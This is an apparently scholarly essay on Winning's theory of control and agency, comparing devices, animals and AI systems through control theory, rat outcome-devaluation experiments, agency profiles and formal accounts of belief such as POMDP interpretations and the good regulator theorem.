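The degree of control depends mainly on the controller's situation. At the reservoir with two valves, a person with a working valve can't start the flow if someone has closed the other one. Effectiveness depends on how finely the controller can distinguish inputs and outputs, and on how fast and accurately it adjusts. Someone who drives to a pub, has several drinks and drives home has the same degree of control over the car on both trips, but steers less effectively on the second. In Rescher's example, a navigator who is the only survivor on a wartime aircraft tries the controls to find out what they do. The aircraft responds to everything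 he does, but he can't make it go where he wants.

A controller can malfunction only if someone or something checks it, as the inspectors do in the factory. Winning says that a broken light switch no longer has the standard that linked its lever to the light. An electrician can call the switch faulty, but it is not faulty by any standard of its own.

This is strange because a norm, as Barandiaran and colleagues use the word, is something a system can fail to meet. A light switch meets its standard while it works and loses the standard when it breaks, so it can never fail to meet it. Winning could say that a switch which fails once in a thousand times still has the pattern, just as Dennett's striped pictures keep their stripes despite some noise. But he would then have to say how many failures the pattern allows, and it is hard to see how anything about the switch could determine that.

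### Information paths and desires

Others have defined control differently. The physicist Donald MacKay held in 1952 that control requires a separate path for information, one that could in principle be interrupted. He later explained this in terms of energy. When someone turns a tap, the hand determines how much water flows but doesn't supply the energy that moves it. MacKay called this active control. With a lever or a train of gears, all the energy of the output comes from the input, and he preferred to call this action and reaction.

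Winning offers the gear shifter as a counterexample, because the rider's hand supplies the energy that moves the derailleur, the part that guides the chain. The example is imperfect because the chain changes gear only while the rider is pedalling, but any lever that moves something in clicks would work as well. The two tests also give different results for the governor, which only adjusts a valve, while the boiler supplies the power. The table's verdicts on the two thermostats come from applying Winning's conditions to devices that he does not discuss in this detail.

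| Device | Discrete inputs and outputs? | Winning's conditions | MacKay's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and planets | No | Regulator | Action and reaction |
| Watt governor | No | Regulator | Active control |
| Wax radiator valve | No | Regulator | Active control |
| Household thermostat with slack | Yes | Autonomous controller | Active control |
| Light switch | Yes | Autonomous controller | Active control |
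| Bicycle gear shifter with clicks | Yes | Autonomous controller | Action and reaction |

MacKay's test is closer to how engineers talk, and it explains that controllers are useful because they let a small force direct a large one. But MacKay didn't intend it to identify whose control it is. He even suggested that "A controls B" roughly means that if we could control A, we could control B.

In 1984 Dennett set a stricter condition, that a controller's states must include desires, "or something 'like' desires", about the states of something else. Winning finds this too anthropomorphic, as he does Rescher's "desired result". He thinks we associate control with desire because we mostly notice controllers when they could serve someone's purposes. That explanation is plausible, but Dennett's condition captures something that Winning's leaves out. A governor brings the engine back toward its usual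 speed after a disturbance, which is at least a little like wanting something, whereas a light switch does nothing when the bulb burns out.

### Why should steps matter?

Discrete steps do not obviously make control a system's own. The lever of a light switch passes through every angle between down and up, so its motion is physically as continuous as the governor's. Smooth devices can also control better than stepped ones. Winning accepts that a governor can regulate very effectively, and he counts how finely a device discriminates as part of its effectiveness.

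Suppose an engineer replaces Watt's linkage with one that sorts speeds into ten ranges and gives the valve a fixed position for each. Later versions have a thousand ranges and positions, then a million. Each version is an autonomous controller and is likely to hold the speed more steadily than the last. With a million positions, the engine's own vibration would hide the difference between one position and the next, and the engine would run just as it does with Watt's smooth linkage. Yet only the stepped linkage would have its own standard of control.

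Winning's argument for steps also has a gap. He reasons that a controller must have discrete alternatives because assuring one result means excluding the others. But at any given speed, the governor sets the valve to one opening and excludes all others, so it meets Rescher's demand for certainty without steps.

He has a better answer to the point about physics. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who described norms as clusters of dispositions with clear gaps between them. A light switch has such a gap. Suppose its lever rests at either 0° or 30°, and a spring pushes it away from the middle. If you let go of the lever at 5°, it falls back to 0°, and at 20° it snaps over to 30°. It can pass through 12° but can't stay there. The spring creates the two categories, regardless of who describes the switch. A smooth dimmer stays wherever you leave it, so dividing its positions into "dim" and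 "bright" requires someone to choose a boundary.

Winning also uses an argument from MacKay. If we knew the position of every molecule in a switch and everything that had acted on it, only one state would be possible at any moment. We can say that the switch has two possible states only if we leave out detail. Selection requires more than one possibility, so it also makes sense only when detail is left out. The observer has to decide what to leave out when describing the governor, whereas the switch's spring has already made the difference between 2° and 5° irrelevant.

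This is a good defence of the claim that some systems have categories that don't depend on an observer, but it doesn't show that control needs categories. The governor's rule, which gives a particular valve opening for each speed, also holds whether or not anyone describes it. Nothing in the governor marks one speed as correct, but the same is true of a light switch and a lit room. And Powers's test for the controlled quantity would pick out the engine's speed without any input from the technician.

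Selective loss of detail does not clearly favour the switch either. Winning cites Antti Hautamäki, who wrote a book on points of view, for the idea that having one means considering some aspects of a thing and ignoring others. A governor does this too, since it responds to the engine's speed and ignores the colour of its paint and the noise in the room. To exclude the governor, Winning has to add that a system must also ignore differences within the aspect it responds to. Dretske gave a good reason for this requirement as a test of whether a device classifies things, but whether it controls them is a separate question.

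The conditions also admit some surprising systems, such as a cave chamber that slowly fills with rainwater and drains only through a natural siphon. When the water reaches the top of the siphon, the chamber begins to drain and a stream outside starts to run. When the water falls to the siphon's lower opening, air gets in and the stream stops until the chamber refills. The cave divides water levels into ranges much as the household thermostat divides temperatures, with the same one bit of memory, and turns the stream on or off accordingly. The flow weakens somewhat as the level drops, but a lamp also dims when the voltage drops. If the light switch is an autonomous controller, it is hard to see why the cave isn't one. Winning himself extends the term to an organism that develops a disease or stays free of it depending on whether some cause is present.

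The minimal perspective in Winning's theory is so simple that a cave can have one. A LessWrong commenter who had read only the abstract of his dissertation worried about nearly the opposite, that "has a perspective" would turn out to contain all the complexity of the theory. Winning can accept that a cave has a perspective, since he already calls the light switch's perspective almost trivially simple. But because a rat and a cave then both have a standard of their own, he must explain the difference between them by the kind of controller each one is.

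## From tracking to choosing: a graded vocabulary for controllers

Winning counts both a light switch and a rat as controllers, though only the rat can learn, change what it seeks and avoid a food that once made it sick. He distinguishes controllers by how their parts fit together and which parts can change. Most of his examples are devices, but there are animal examples of each kind too.

| Kind of controller | What distinguishes it | Device | Animal |
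|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate | Several inputs or outputs | Heating controller that reads indoor and outdoor temperature | Worm that responds to both temperature and food |
| Multidimensional | One input or output has several components | Joystick, whose position has two coordinates | Monkey's eye movement, which has a direction and a size |
| Composite | Several controllers work as one | Autopilot that works through a ship's power steering | Cat whose spinal cord times its steps while its brain sets the pace |
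| Variable | The outputs, or the links from inputs to outputs, can change | Keyboard that switches between QWERTY and Dvorak layouts | Worm that stops seeking its usual temperature when starved |
| Metamorphic | The categories for sorting inputs can change | Digital camera with a choice of resolutions | Rat that learns to tell apart two smells it used to treat as one |
| Coordinator | The output follows the input up or down a scale | Digital volume knob | Pigeon whose eyes turn left as its head turns right |
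| Servomechanism | A coordinator moves the setpoint of a feedback loop | Ship's power steering in port, where the setpoint follows the wheel | Rabbit whose body holds a higher temperature during a fever |

Powers's layered loops are servomechanisms, since each layer changes the reference values of the layer below. But Winning would have to call a perfectly smooth animal reflex a regulator, as he does the Watt governor.

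Thirst changes a controller in two of these ways at once. A dehydrated animal notices signs of water that it would otherwise ignore, and is more likely to act on them. Winning compares such motivational systems to the layout switch on a keyboard, which changes what each key does, though they can also alter which inputs the animal distinguishes.

The kinds cannot be ranked on a single scale, since a camera can be metamorphic and otherwise very simple. Winning holds that an agent is multivariate, multidimensional, composite, variable and metamorphic, but an office photocopier arguably is too, so something else must distinguish the rat from the photocopier.

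### Following a target and learning from error

Winning's weak goal-directedness starts with targeting, in which one controller aims another. In a heat-seeking missile, one part follows the heat of an aircraft and another steers accordingly. Targeting is guided if the aim keeps changing during the chase, as when a dragonfly pursues a midge, whereas a snake's strike is unguided. The missile is only weakly goal-directed because it need not represent what it will do to the aircraft or whether hitting it would be good.

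*E. coli* falls short even of this. The philosopher Tyler Burge counts swimming as action in *Paramecium*, a larger single-celled organism, but not in *E. coli*, because the bacterium can't steer. Winning suggests that targeting explains the difference. The bacterium does make progress toward food because of how it is organised, and the ethologist David McFarland called this goal-seeking. But Winning sets this idea aside because it may depend on an observer's view of what the goal is.

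A strongly goal-directed system uses reward or error to change the links between its inputs and outputs. A household thermostat uses error to switch the furnace on or off, but never to change its own rule. In an example from Dretske, a bird that vomits after eating a poisonous monarch butterfly later avoids both monarchs and the harmless viceroys that resemble them.

A robot could learn in a similar way by keeping a number *V* for how well pressing a lever has paid. After each press that earns a reward *r*, it applies the rule

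new *V* = *V* + 0.1 × (*r* − *V*).

If *V* starts at 0 and every press earns a reward of 1, *V* rises to 0.1, then 0.19, and reaches about 0.96 after thirty presses. The robot now presses readily, but *V* would be the same whether the reward was food, money or a green light.

Despite the names, strong goal-directedness does not include the weak kind. This robot learns from reward but follows no target. The missile has only the weak kind, because it follows a target and does not learn. Winning describes an even stronger form that combines the two, in which a system seeks an object and remembers which ways of getting it worked.

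### What it means for a controller to have a model

Engineers and biologists use "model" for several things, and Winning separates three:

- **An implicit model** is just the controller's way of linking inputs to outputs. A light switch has one, and so does a digger wasp.
- **A stored model** keeps information about things that the controller isn't currently detecting. A robot vacuum cleaner may keep a map of the house, and a jay remembers where it hid its food.
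- **A predictive model** gives the results of events or actions that haven't happened. A chess computer uses one to compare moves, and some psychologists think that rats use one to compare actions.

The wasp's routine begins with finding a grasshopper and ends with storing it in a burrow. Each step cues the next, so the wasp needs no representation of the whole plan. Philosophers have made the wasp a standard example of inflexibility, although Fred Keijzer has argued that real wasps are more flexible than the story suggests.

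### Selecting and choosing

The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves when someone shakes it. Only the smallest reach the bottom. The toy selects balls by size but doesn't choose them. Winning defines an agent as a controller that can choose.

Winning takes the distinction between choosing and picking from T. F. Daveney, who argued in 1964 that people choose between states of affairs, and choose the one they consider best. A carpenter who compares several tools and takes the one that will do the job best is choosing, while someone who takes a face-down card for a magic trick is only picking. In ordinary English we do say "choose a card", but Winning needs only the difference between the two cases, not these particular words for it.

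A state of affairs is more than an opportunity to act. An animal that registers a banana only as something to eat now cannot register that it might feed another animal or be worth hiding for later. To do that, the animal has to represent the banana as existing independently of the animal's current use for it.

Winning explains this with a drinks can on a desk. If you raise your head, the top of the can looks rounder, but you don't take the can to have moved. If you tilted the can to get the same view, you would take yourself to have moved it. Suppose you'd prefer the can on a shelf, where it is less likely to spill. Lowering your head would change your view much as raising the can would, but it wouldn't satisfy you, because your preference is about where the can is. You also have to keep track of when you can control the can's position, which you can do with your hand around it but not with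 your hand in your lap.

The example challenges Powers's claim that organisms control what they sense. If you were controlling only the image in your eye, lowering your head would be enough. Powers could reply that you control a higher-level perception, the can's position relative to the shelf, which stays the same when your head moves. This is a good reply, but the higher-level control loop then needs much the same ability that Winning describes.

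In a simpler controller, each internal state has a fixed role. A thermostat's reading measures the room's temperature and its output commands the furnace, and these roles can't be swapped. In a chooser, "the can is on the shelf" can be the content of a belief, which ought to match the world, or of a preference, which the world ought to match. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Winning thinks a system can have reasons of its own once the same content can play both roles. For example, your reason for moving the can might be that you believed it was near the edge and preferred it elsewhere.

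He concludes from this that you can believe only what you could also prefer. He admits that this seems wrong for "the sky is blue", since nobody controls the colour of the sky. But if you found buttons that changed it, you could prefer one colour to another, and he thinks that this capacity is enough. This answer works less well for arithmetic. People have beliefs about whether seven is even, but no button could make it even, and it is hard to say what preferring that would involve. His condition fits beliefs about things that could have been otherwise much better than it fits belief in general.

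A chooser also has to predict what its available actions would lead to and compare those results. It can't store a preference for every pair of results. If results differ in twenty yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible results and 550 billion pairs. Winning follows the philosopher John Pollock, who proposed that agents store how much they like particular features and work out preferences between results when they need them. If these likings simply added up, the agent in this example would need to store only twenty numbers.

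### When food loses its value

Psychologists test whether an animal acts on the outcome it expects by making that outcome worse and seeing what the animal does. In a design by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that Winning describes, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Later, with no lever available, the rats eat some pellets and receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them feel sick. After a few such meals, they refuse the pellets. When the lever comes back, they press it less, although pressing has never made them ill. The test provides no pellets, so the rats can't learn during it that pressing now earns something unpleasant.

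Christopher Adams and Dickinson reported an early version in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind free. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food, so a general loss of interest in eating could not explain the result. Adams reported in 1982 that the effect depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 did not.

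The test withholds pellets because they would hide the difference between a rat that learns *V* by pressing and one that predicts outcomes. For the first rat, *V* is 0.96 after thirty rewarded presses, and later sickness doesn't change it because the rat isn't pressing at the time. In the test each press earns 0, so *V* falls to 0.57 after five presses, whether or not the rat has come to dislike the food. Suppose the second rat expects a pellet from 90% of presses. If the value of a pellet falls from 1 to −1, the value of pressing drops at once from 0.9 to −0.9. If the experimenter put the pellets back, each press would earn the first rat −1, and its *V* would fall below zero on the seventh press. Both rats would then stop pressing, so the test couldn't tell them apart.

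Psychologists call the first pattern a habit and the second goal-directed action. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017) states the usual theory that a habit links a stimulus to a response, while goal-directed behaviour links a response to its outcome. This usage conflicts with Winning's, in which a habit that an animal has learned through reward is strongly goal-directed.

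Other experiments have found both patterns. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* used two levers that earned different foods, and reduced the value of one food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. Neither lever delivered food for the first five minutes of the test. The rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten (*F*(1,27) = 26.33, *p* < 0.001) in all three groups, regardless of drug treatment. Using two levers helps because a rat that was merely full or tired would press both less.

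*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* tested how drugs that block dopamine receptors affect habits after exposure to amphetamine. In one experiment, rats trained to dislike their food pressed the lever as much as rats with no aversion when pressing earned no food. They went to the food tray less often, though (*F*(1,28) = 10.576, *p* < 0.01), so they had learned the aversion. When pressing earned the food again, control rats with the aversion, which had received saline instead of the dopamine blocker eticlopride, pressed less, as the learning rule predicts. Those that had received eticlopride kept pressing at about the same rate as rats with no aversion.

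Small changes in training can determine whether a behavior is goal-directed or habitual. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* compared three groups of rats that had earned the same number of rewards. After the rats' drink was paired with an injection that made them sick, lever pressing in the unrewarded test fell in only two of the groups. Pressing didn't change in other rats that received the injection separately from the drink, so the injection alone did not cause the drop. Vandaele and colleagues' title points to another influence, the insertion of the lever into the cage, which can act as the stimulus for a habit. *Stimulus control of habits* also reports habits that were tied to a particular signal and did not weaken when the food lost its value.

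These results make it hard to say simply that rats are or aren't choosers. The same rat can press a lever out of habit while its visits to the food tray depend on how much it now values the food. Winning can accept this, because he identifies the agent with the whole control system and allows that simpler controllers produce much of its behaviour. But we then can't infer from a system's passing his threshold whether a given movement was a choice.

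He takes the lithium chloride experiments to show that rats pass. The rats first register sickness as something that happens to them and later treat it as something they can avoid, so the same content plays both roles. Sterelny is more cautious about the related experiments with two foods. He suggests that separate hunger systems for protein and carbohydrate might each predict the results of actions, with the stronger drive winning. The rat would then never compare the two outcomes, and Sterelny thinks real preferences require that comparison.

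The lithium chloride experiments also leave a gap in Winning's argument. They show that a rat's action depends on how much it currently values the outcome, but not that the rat represents the outcome as sometimes within its control and sometimes beyond it. Powers's report that animals press less when they receive free pellets comes closer to showing this, though an animal with more food might press less because it is less hungry.

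### Commitment

People can also act against what they feel like doing because they have decided to. Winning calls agents with this ability committal and agents without it inclinational, and he thinks most other animals are inclinational. He relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who asked how an intention formed on Monday to go to Los Angeles on Thursday could explain the trip, when the desire to go may have gone by then. Bratman answers that an intention controls conduct, whereas a desire only competes to influence it. An intention also resists reconsideration and rules out conflicting plans, such as a day at the San Diego Zoo.

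Winning extends commitment to beliefs and desires, and offers a hypothesis about how the brain produces it. Some researchers think the brain contains emulators, circuits that simulate how the body will respond to a command so that movement needn't wait for slow signals from the limbs. Winning proposes that other circuits emulate a person's own inclinations. These could produce the effects of wanting to go to work in someone who would rather go to the beach, and compete with the real inclination for control of the muscles. He does not test this hypothesis, but it fits the fact that a commitment is not a prediction. Someone can buy a lottery ticket intending to win while fully expecting to lose.

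### Other places to draw the line

Winning calls his definition a demanding reference point, not the only correct one. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a similar standard: an agent must model the world, compare the consequences of its possible actions and select the action that best advances its goals. Like Winning, the paper allows other fields to use other definitions.

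*A minimalist account of agency in physics* requires much less of an agent. It must only sort the data it receives and use the result in its next interaction with its surroundings. More complex agents add internal feedback, then a memory of past patterns, then simulations of situations that have never occurred. Even a single electron could in principle be an agent if it sorted its interactions by its position and spin and used the result afterwards. The paper concedes that this is counterintuitive, but it also says that an elementary particle can't be an agent because it has no parts, and that an atom counts only if we regard it as made of smaller particles. Whether an atom is an agent then depends on how someone describes it, the kind of dependence Winning wanted to avoid.

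Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, puts the threshold for agency near the top of that scale. He holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if it took one action or another. The definition covers natural and artificial systems.

An earlier paper sets out the reasoning in terms of Friston's free-energy principle. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, write the free energy of a system as

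*F* = −log P(*o* | *m*) + KL[Q(*s*) ‖ P(*s* | *o*, *m*)].

Here *o* is what the system senses, *m* is its model and *s* is the hidden state of the world. The first term is large when the model makes the sensation improbable. The second measures how far the system's estimate Q is from the best estimate the model allows, and is zero when they match. An overheated animal can reduce *F* by revising its estimate or by moving into the shade, which changes what it senses. Many systems can be described as reducing *F* from moment to moment, but Beni and Friston reserve "genuine" agency for those that also compare the free energy they could expect after different actions. They say that people, unlike the weather, can have goals.

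A single *E. coli* meets the minimalist threshold for agency because it sorts chemical conditions and uses the result to time its next tumble. It doesn't seem to meet the stricter threshold, since nothing in the known mechanism represents where the cell would end up if it tumbled now instead of a second later. When it prepares for a shortage of oxygen, it anticipates a change in its surroundings, not the result of an action it might take. Beni and Friston therefore say that single cells lack advanced agency, but they don't regard simpler kinds of goal-directedness as fake, so part of the disagreement is about the word "agency". The rest is about whether systems that compare possible actions differ from simpler ones in kind or only in degree. Miehling and colleagues favour a scale, on which a system has more agency if its model captures the effects of intervening and not just correlations.

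Winning's threshold also differs from Davoody Beni's counterfactual one. Suppose a school's heating controller simulates tomorrow's temperatures under several boiler schedules and picks the schedule with the best result. It models the outcomes of its own actions, so it appears to meet Davoody Beni's condition. But if its program always assumes that the boiler works, it cannot represent the temperature as beyond its control, so it fails Winning's.

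An engineer could add a variable that records whether the boiler is out of service, and have the controller open the blinds on sunny days when the boiler is out. The controller would then treat the same temperature as something it can change in different ways at different times, and sometimes not at all. If it also had the other features on Winning's list, he would find it hard to deny that it chooses. He might not want to deny it, since he means his vocabulary to apply literally to robots as well as animals. But someone who thinks the rat has something the heating controller lacks would have to look for it outside his list.

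## Can one vocabulary translate between the disciplines?

Four words cause much of the confusion when people from different fields discuss the same system. The table gives a typical meaning of each word in each field.

| Word | Control engineering | Theoretical biology | Robotics and AI | Philosophy of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Produces its outputs without outside intervention | Consists of processes that keep one another going | Chooses what to do without step-by-step human direction | Acts on reasons and decisions of one's own |
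| Goal | A setpoint or objective that a designer or user supplies | A condition the organism must meet to go on existing | A target state, or a reward to maximise | An end that someone wants or intends |
| Memory | Any internal state through which past inputs affect the output | A lasting physical trace of past conditions | Stored data that a program can look up | Something a person recalls and can reason from |
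| Action | The controller's output | A change the organism makes to its exchange with its surroundings, under its own norms | Any option that the program selects | Something a person does that is intentional under some description |

An argument that starts with one meaning and ends with another can go from true statements to a false conclusion:

- A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous, since it works all week with nobody guiding it. Autonomous systems must keep themselves going or perish. So the vacuum cleaner has something to lose when its battery runs down.
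- A program's goal in training was to score points. People want what they have as a goal. So the program wants points, even if it no longer receives any.
- The methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors are a memory of the last few seconds. People can reason from what they remember. So the bacterium can reason that the water was sweeter a moment ago.
- A heating controller's last action was to open a valve, which flooded the basement. People are answerable for their actions. So the controller is to blame.

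One definition per field would not be enough, because researchers within a field disagree too. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* collects definitions from 1990s AI and robotics. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in their textbook that a truly autonomous agent should be able to cope with many environments, given time to adapt. The roboticist Tim Smithers reserved "autonomous" for systems whose self-steering keeps evolving, so that an observer can't predict it. He complained that loose usage had made such systems hard to distinguish from merely self-regulating ones.

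### Translating into controller terms

Winning's graded vocabulary replaces the disputed words with descriptions of what a controller can sort, store, change and compare. A fair test of it is to translate claims people actually make.

*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how, as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, some cells seem to sacrifice themselves to protect the colony. In controller terms, each cell responds to its chemical surroundings with one of several outputs, including its own death. This description avoids suggesting that the cell weighed its life against its neighbours' lives. But it also leaves out the benefit to the neighbours, so it would apply equally to a cell whose death helped no others. An evolutionary biologist needs that benefit to explain why the trait persists.

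An AI example is the claim that a software assistant remembers its user's love of trains and is planning her trip to Lisbon. "Remembers" becomes "has a stored model". "Is planning" could mean two things. The assistant may use a predictive model to compare itineraries, or each booking may cue the next, as in the digger wasp's routine. The translation helps by forcing a choice between these, because the two kinds of assistant will behave differently when the night train is full. But it leaves out the user, who supplied the goal and authorised the bookings. If she hates the trip, then it went wrong, even if every part of the assistant worked as designed.

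In both cases, translation preserves the mechanism but loses the cost, benefit and authority. Winning also gives old words new meanings, since his term "strongly goal-directed" covers what psychologists call habits.

### A profile in place of a yes or no

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by its position on five dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent:

- **Goal-directedness.** At the lowest level, the system seeks out or restores certain states, and attributing goals to it helps to predict it. At a high level, it works out the value of an action from what the action leads to and how good that outcome is.
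- **Autonomy.** The system starts its own activity. It has more autonomy if it relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy.** It affects the world without someone else carrying out or supervising what it does.
- **Planning.** It coordinates decisions over time, having learned that some outcomes are useful as steps toward others.
- **Intentionality.** It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

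The profiles below follow Dung's examples, with "unclear" where he leaves the matter open.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Minimal | Minimal | Some | None | None |
| Cat | At least minimal | High | High | At least minimal | Unclear |
| Game-playing program that learns from rewards | At least minimal | At least minimal | Low, in a virtual world only | At least minimal | Unclear |
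| Language model without tools | Minimal | None | None | Very limited | Unclear |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | High | High | None | High | High |

On Dung's account, "A has more agency than B", taken literally, is true only if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, therefore has neither more nor less agency than a cat. This is a good result, because to rank them on a single scale we would have to decide how much planning makes up for being unable to move. Each dimension also has its own tests. Researchers can test for the higher level of goal-directedness by making an outcome less valuable, as in the experiments with rats and lithium chloride. For autonomy and efficacy, it is usually enough to watch who starts and completes an activity.

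A single dimension can still have the same ambiguity, though. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, uses a similar five-part profile but scores learning and autonomy separately. Bent gives a standard robot vacuum cleaner an intermediate score for autonomy, because it runs unaided and recovers from simple errors, and a very low one for learning. Dung counts learning as part of autonomy, so the same machine would score near the bottom for autonomy on his profile.

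Dung also requires an account of agency to be neutral about a system's origin and material, since otherwise it might rule out artificial agents from the start. This is reasonable for comparing AI systems, but none of his dimensions covers whether a system maintains itself, so closure theorists could not use the profile to state what they consider the most important difference between a bacterium and a robot.

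### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets out exact conditions for describing a machine as having beliefs and a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker gets only indirect evidence of the true state of the world.

Suppose a machine in internal state *m* produces the output ω(*m*), and the input *i* then moves it to state *m*′. An interpretation of the machine has three parts:

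- a model κ(*h*′, *i* | *h*, *a*), the probability that the hidden state *h* produces the input *i* and turns into *h*′ when the machine's output is *a*;
- a belief ψ(*h* | *m*), the probability that the interpretation assigns to *h* when the machine is in state *m*;
- a reward for each combination of hidden state and output, which represents the goal.

The belief has to change in the way Bayes' rule requires. For every input that the model allows,

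ψ(*h*′ | *m*′) = P(*h*′, *i* | *m*) ÷ P(*i* | *m*),

where P(*h*′, *i* | *m*) is the sum of κ(*h*′, *i* | *h*, ω(*m*)) × ψ(*h* | *m*) over all *h*, and P(*i* | *m*) is the sum of P(*h*′, *i* | *m*) over all *h*′. The output ω(*m*) must also be the one that earns the most reward in the long run, given the belief, with later rewards counting for less.

For example, a café awning's controller might have two states, Out and In, named after the position each puts the awning in. At the end of every minute, a sensor reports whether that minute was wet or dry. The controller goes into Out after a wet minute and In after a dry one. If the model assumes that each minute has the same weather as the last with probability 0.8, the interpretation maps Out to a 0.8 probability of rain in the current minute and In to a 0.2 probability.

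| State | Report | Probability of the report | Probability of the report and rain next minute | Rain next minute, given the report | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Wet | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 | Out |
| Out | Dry | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 | In |
| In | Wet | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.8 | Out |
| In | Dry | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 | In |

In every row, Bayes' rule gives the same probability that the interpretation assigns to the new state. Suppose the reward is one point when the awning is out in rain or retracted in dry weather. Each state's output then earns 0.8 points on average, against 0.2 for the alternative. The awning doesn't affect the weather, so the best output for this minute is also best in the long run. Both conditions hold, so we can consistently describe the controller as expecting the weather to persist and wanting to keep the tables dry.

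But we could also assume that the weather changes in 80% of minutes. Out then corresponds to a 0.2 probability of rain, and In to 0.8. If the reward is for having the awning out when it is dry, perhaps as a sunshade, both conditions hold again. The same controller now has the opposite belief and the opposite goal. Weather records could show that one of the two models is false, but Biehl and Virgo don't require beliefs to be correct, only consistent, so a false model is no reason to reject an interpretation.

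The condition is also too strict in one respect. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, proved that if every input can take a finite-state machine from any state to any other, a consistent interpretation must assign the same belief to all its states. Suppose a fault sends the awning's controller to the wrong state once in a million minutes. After "dry" it might be in either state, so the interpretation would have to assign both states the same belief about the next minute. This rare fault rules out every informative interpretation, though the controller works almost exactly as before. Nerve cells are much noisier than this controller. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover approximate reasoning.

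Their method also requires full knowledge of a machine's internal states, which is realistic for an awning but not for a rat. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) avoids this requirement by interpreting only a system's outward behaviour.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that a good regulator must be a model of whatever it regulates. They used "regulator" for anything that keeps a system within bounds, whereas Winning uses it for devices without categories of their own. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the 1970 proof covered only regulators that were no more complex than necessary. Artificial life researchers have since built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model.

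Virgo, Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci prove a different theorem that holds for every good regulator. Let *x* be the state of the agent and *y* the state of its environment. An observer chooses a good set *G*, containing the pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *R* that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The theorem shows that this is true exactly when the observer can consistently attribute two things to the agent:

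- ψ(*x*), the environmental states it takes to be possible, which are all the *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*;
- φ(*x*), the environmental states that satisfy it, which are all the *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *G*.

Everything in ψ(*x*) must also be in φ(*x*). These beliefs specify only what is possible, not how probable it is. After each reading, the new belief must include every state that is still possible given the old belief, the agent's output and the reading. It may also include states that this information rules out, so the agent can forget.

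A simplified thermostat has two states, "on" and "off". The room warms by 1°C a step with the furnace on and cools by 1°C a step with it off. After each step the thermostat reads the temperature, switches on at 19°C, switches off at 21°C, and otherwise keeps its state. The good set is every temperature from 19°C to 21°C. Starting from "on" at 19°C, the system goes through (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20), then returns to the start. These four pairs form *R*. "On" therefore corresponds to the belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and "off" to the belief that it is at 20 or 21°C.

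When the furnace is on, the next temperature can only be 20 or 21°C. If the thermostat reads 20, it keeps the furnace on, and its belief is again "19 or 20", which is true but less exact than the reading. If it reads 21, it switches the furnace off, and its belief becomes "20 or 21".

This translates reliably in both directions between the language of control and a very minimal kind of belief. It also applies to an organism that regulates only its own body, which an observer can describe as having a model of its surroundings. But the proof is short because, as Virgo and colleagues say, the beliefs are "really just" the set *R* in another form. Even a doorstop counts as having a belief about the room, though that belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, depend on every clue. Virgo and colleagues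 do not yet have a measure of how far a system is from the trivial case.

The observer also chooses where the agent ends, what counts as good, and which *R* to use. If the householder decides that only 15°C is good enough, the thermostat stops being a good regulator, although nothing in it has changed.

### Can belief be translated on its own?

Davidson would have denied that either theory translates the word "belief". In "Mental Events" (1970), he argued that we can attribute a belief to someone only together with many other beliefs and desires, and only by assuming that she is largely rational. As we learn more about her, we revise the whole set so that it still makes sense. Physics has no such standard, so Davidson concluded that no strict law could link beliefs to physical states.

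Davidson's later essay "Rational Animals" (1982) discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. We say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree? Davidson thought that a belief about a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, and that without them nothing makes it a belief about a tree.

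The formal theories offer a partial reply, because they don't translate one belief at a time. Biehl and Virgo assign beliefs to all of a machine's states at once, together with a goal, and their conditions include a standard of rationality. The awning illustrates Davidson's point, since we could reverse its belief only by also reversing its goal. But the theories don't explain what makes a belief a belief about rain. "Rain" is only a label for one of two hidden states, and the awning's controller would satisfy the same equations if its sensor were under a leaking pipe.

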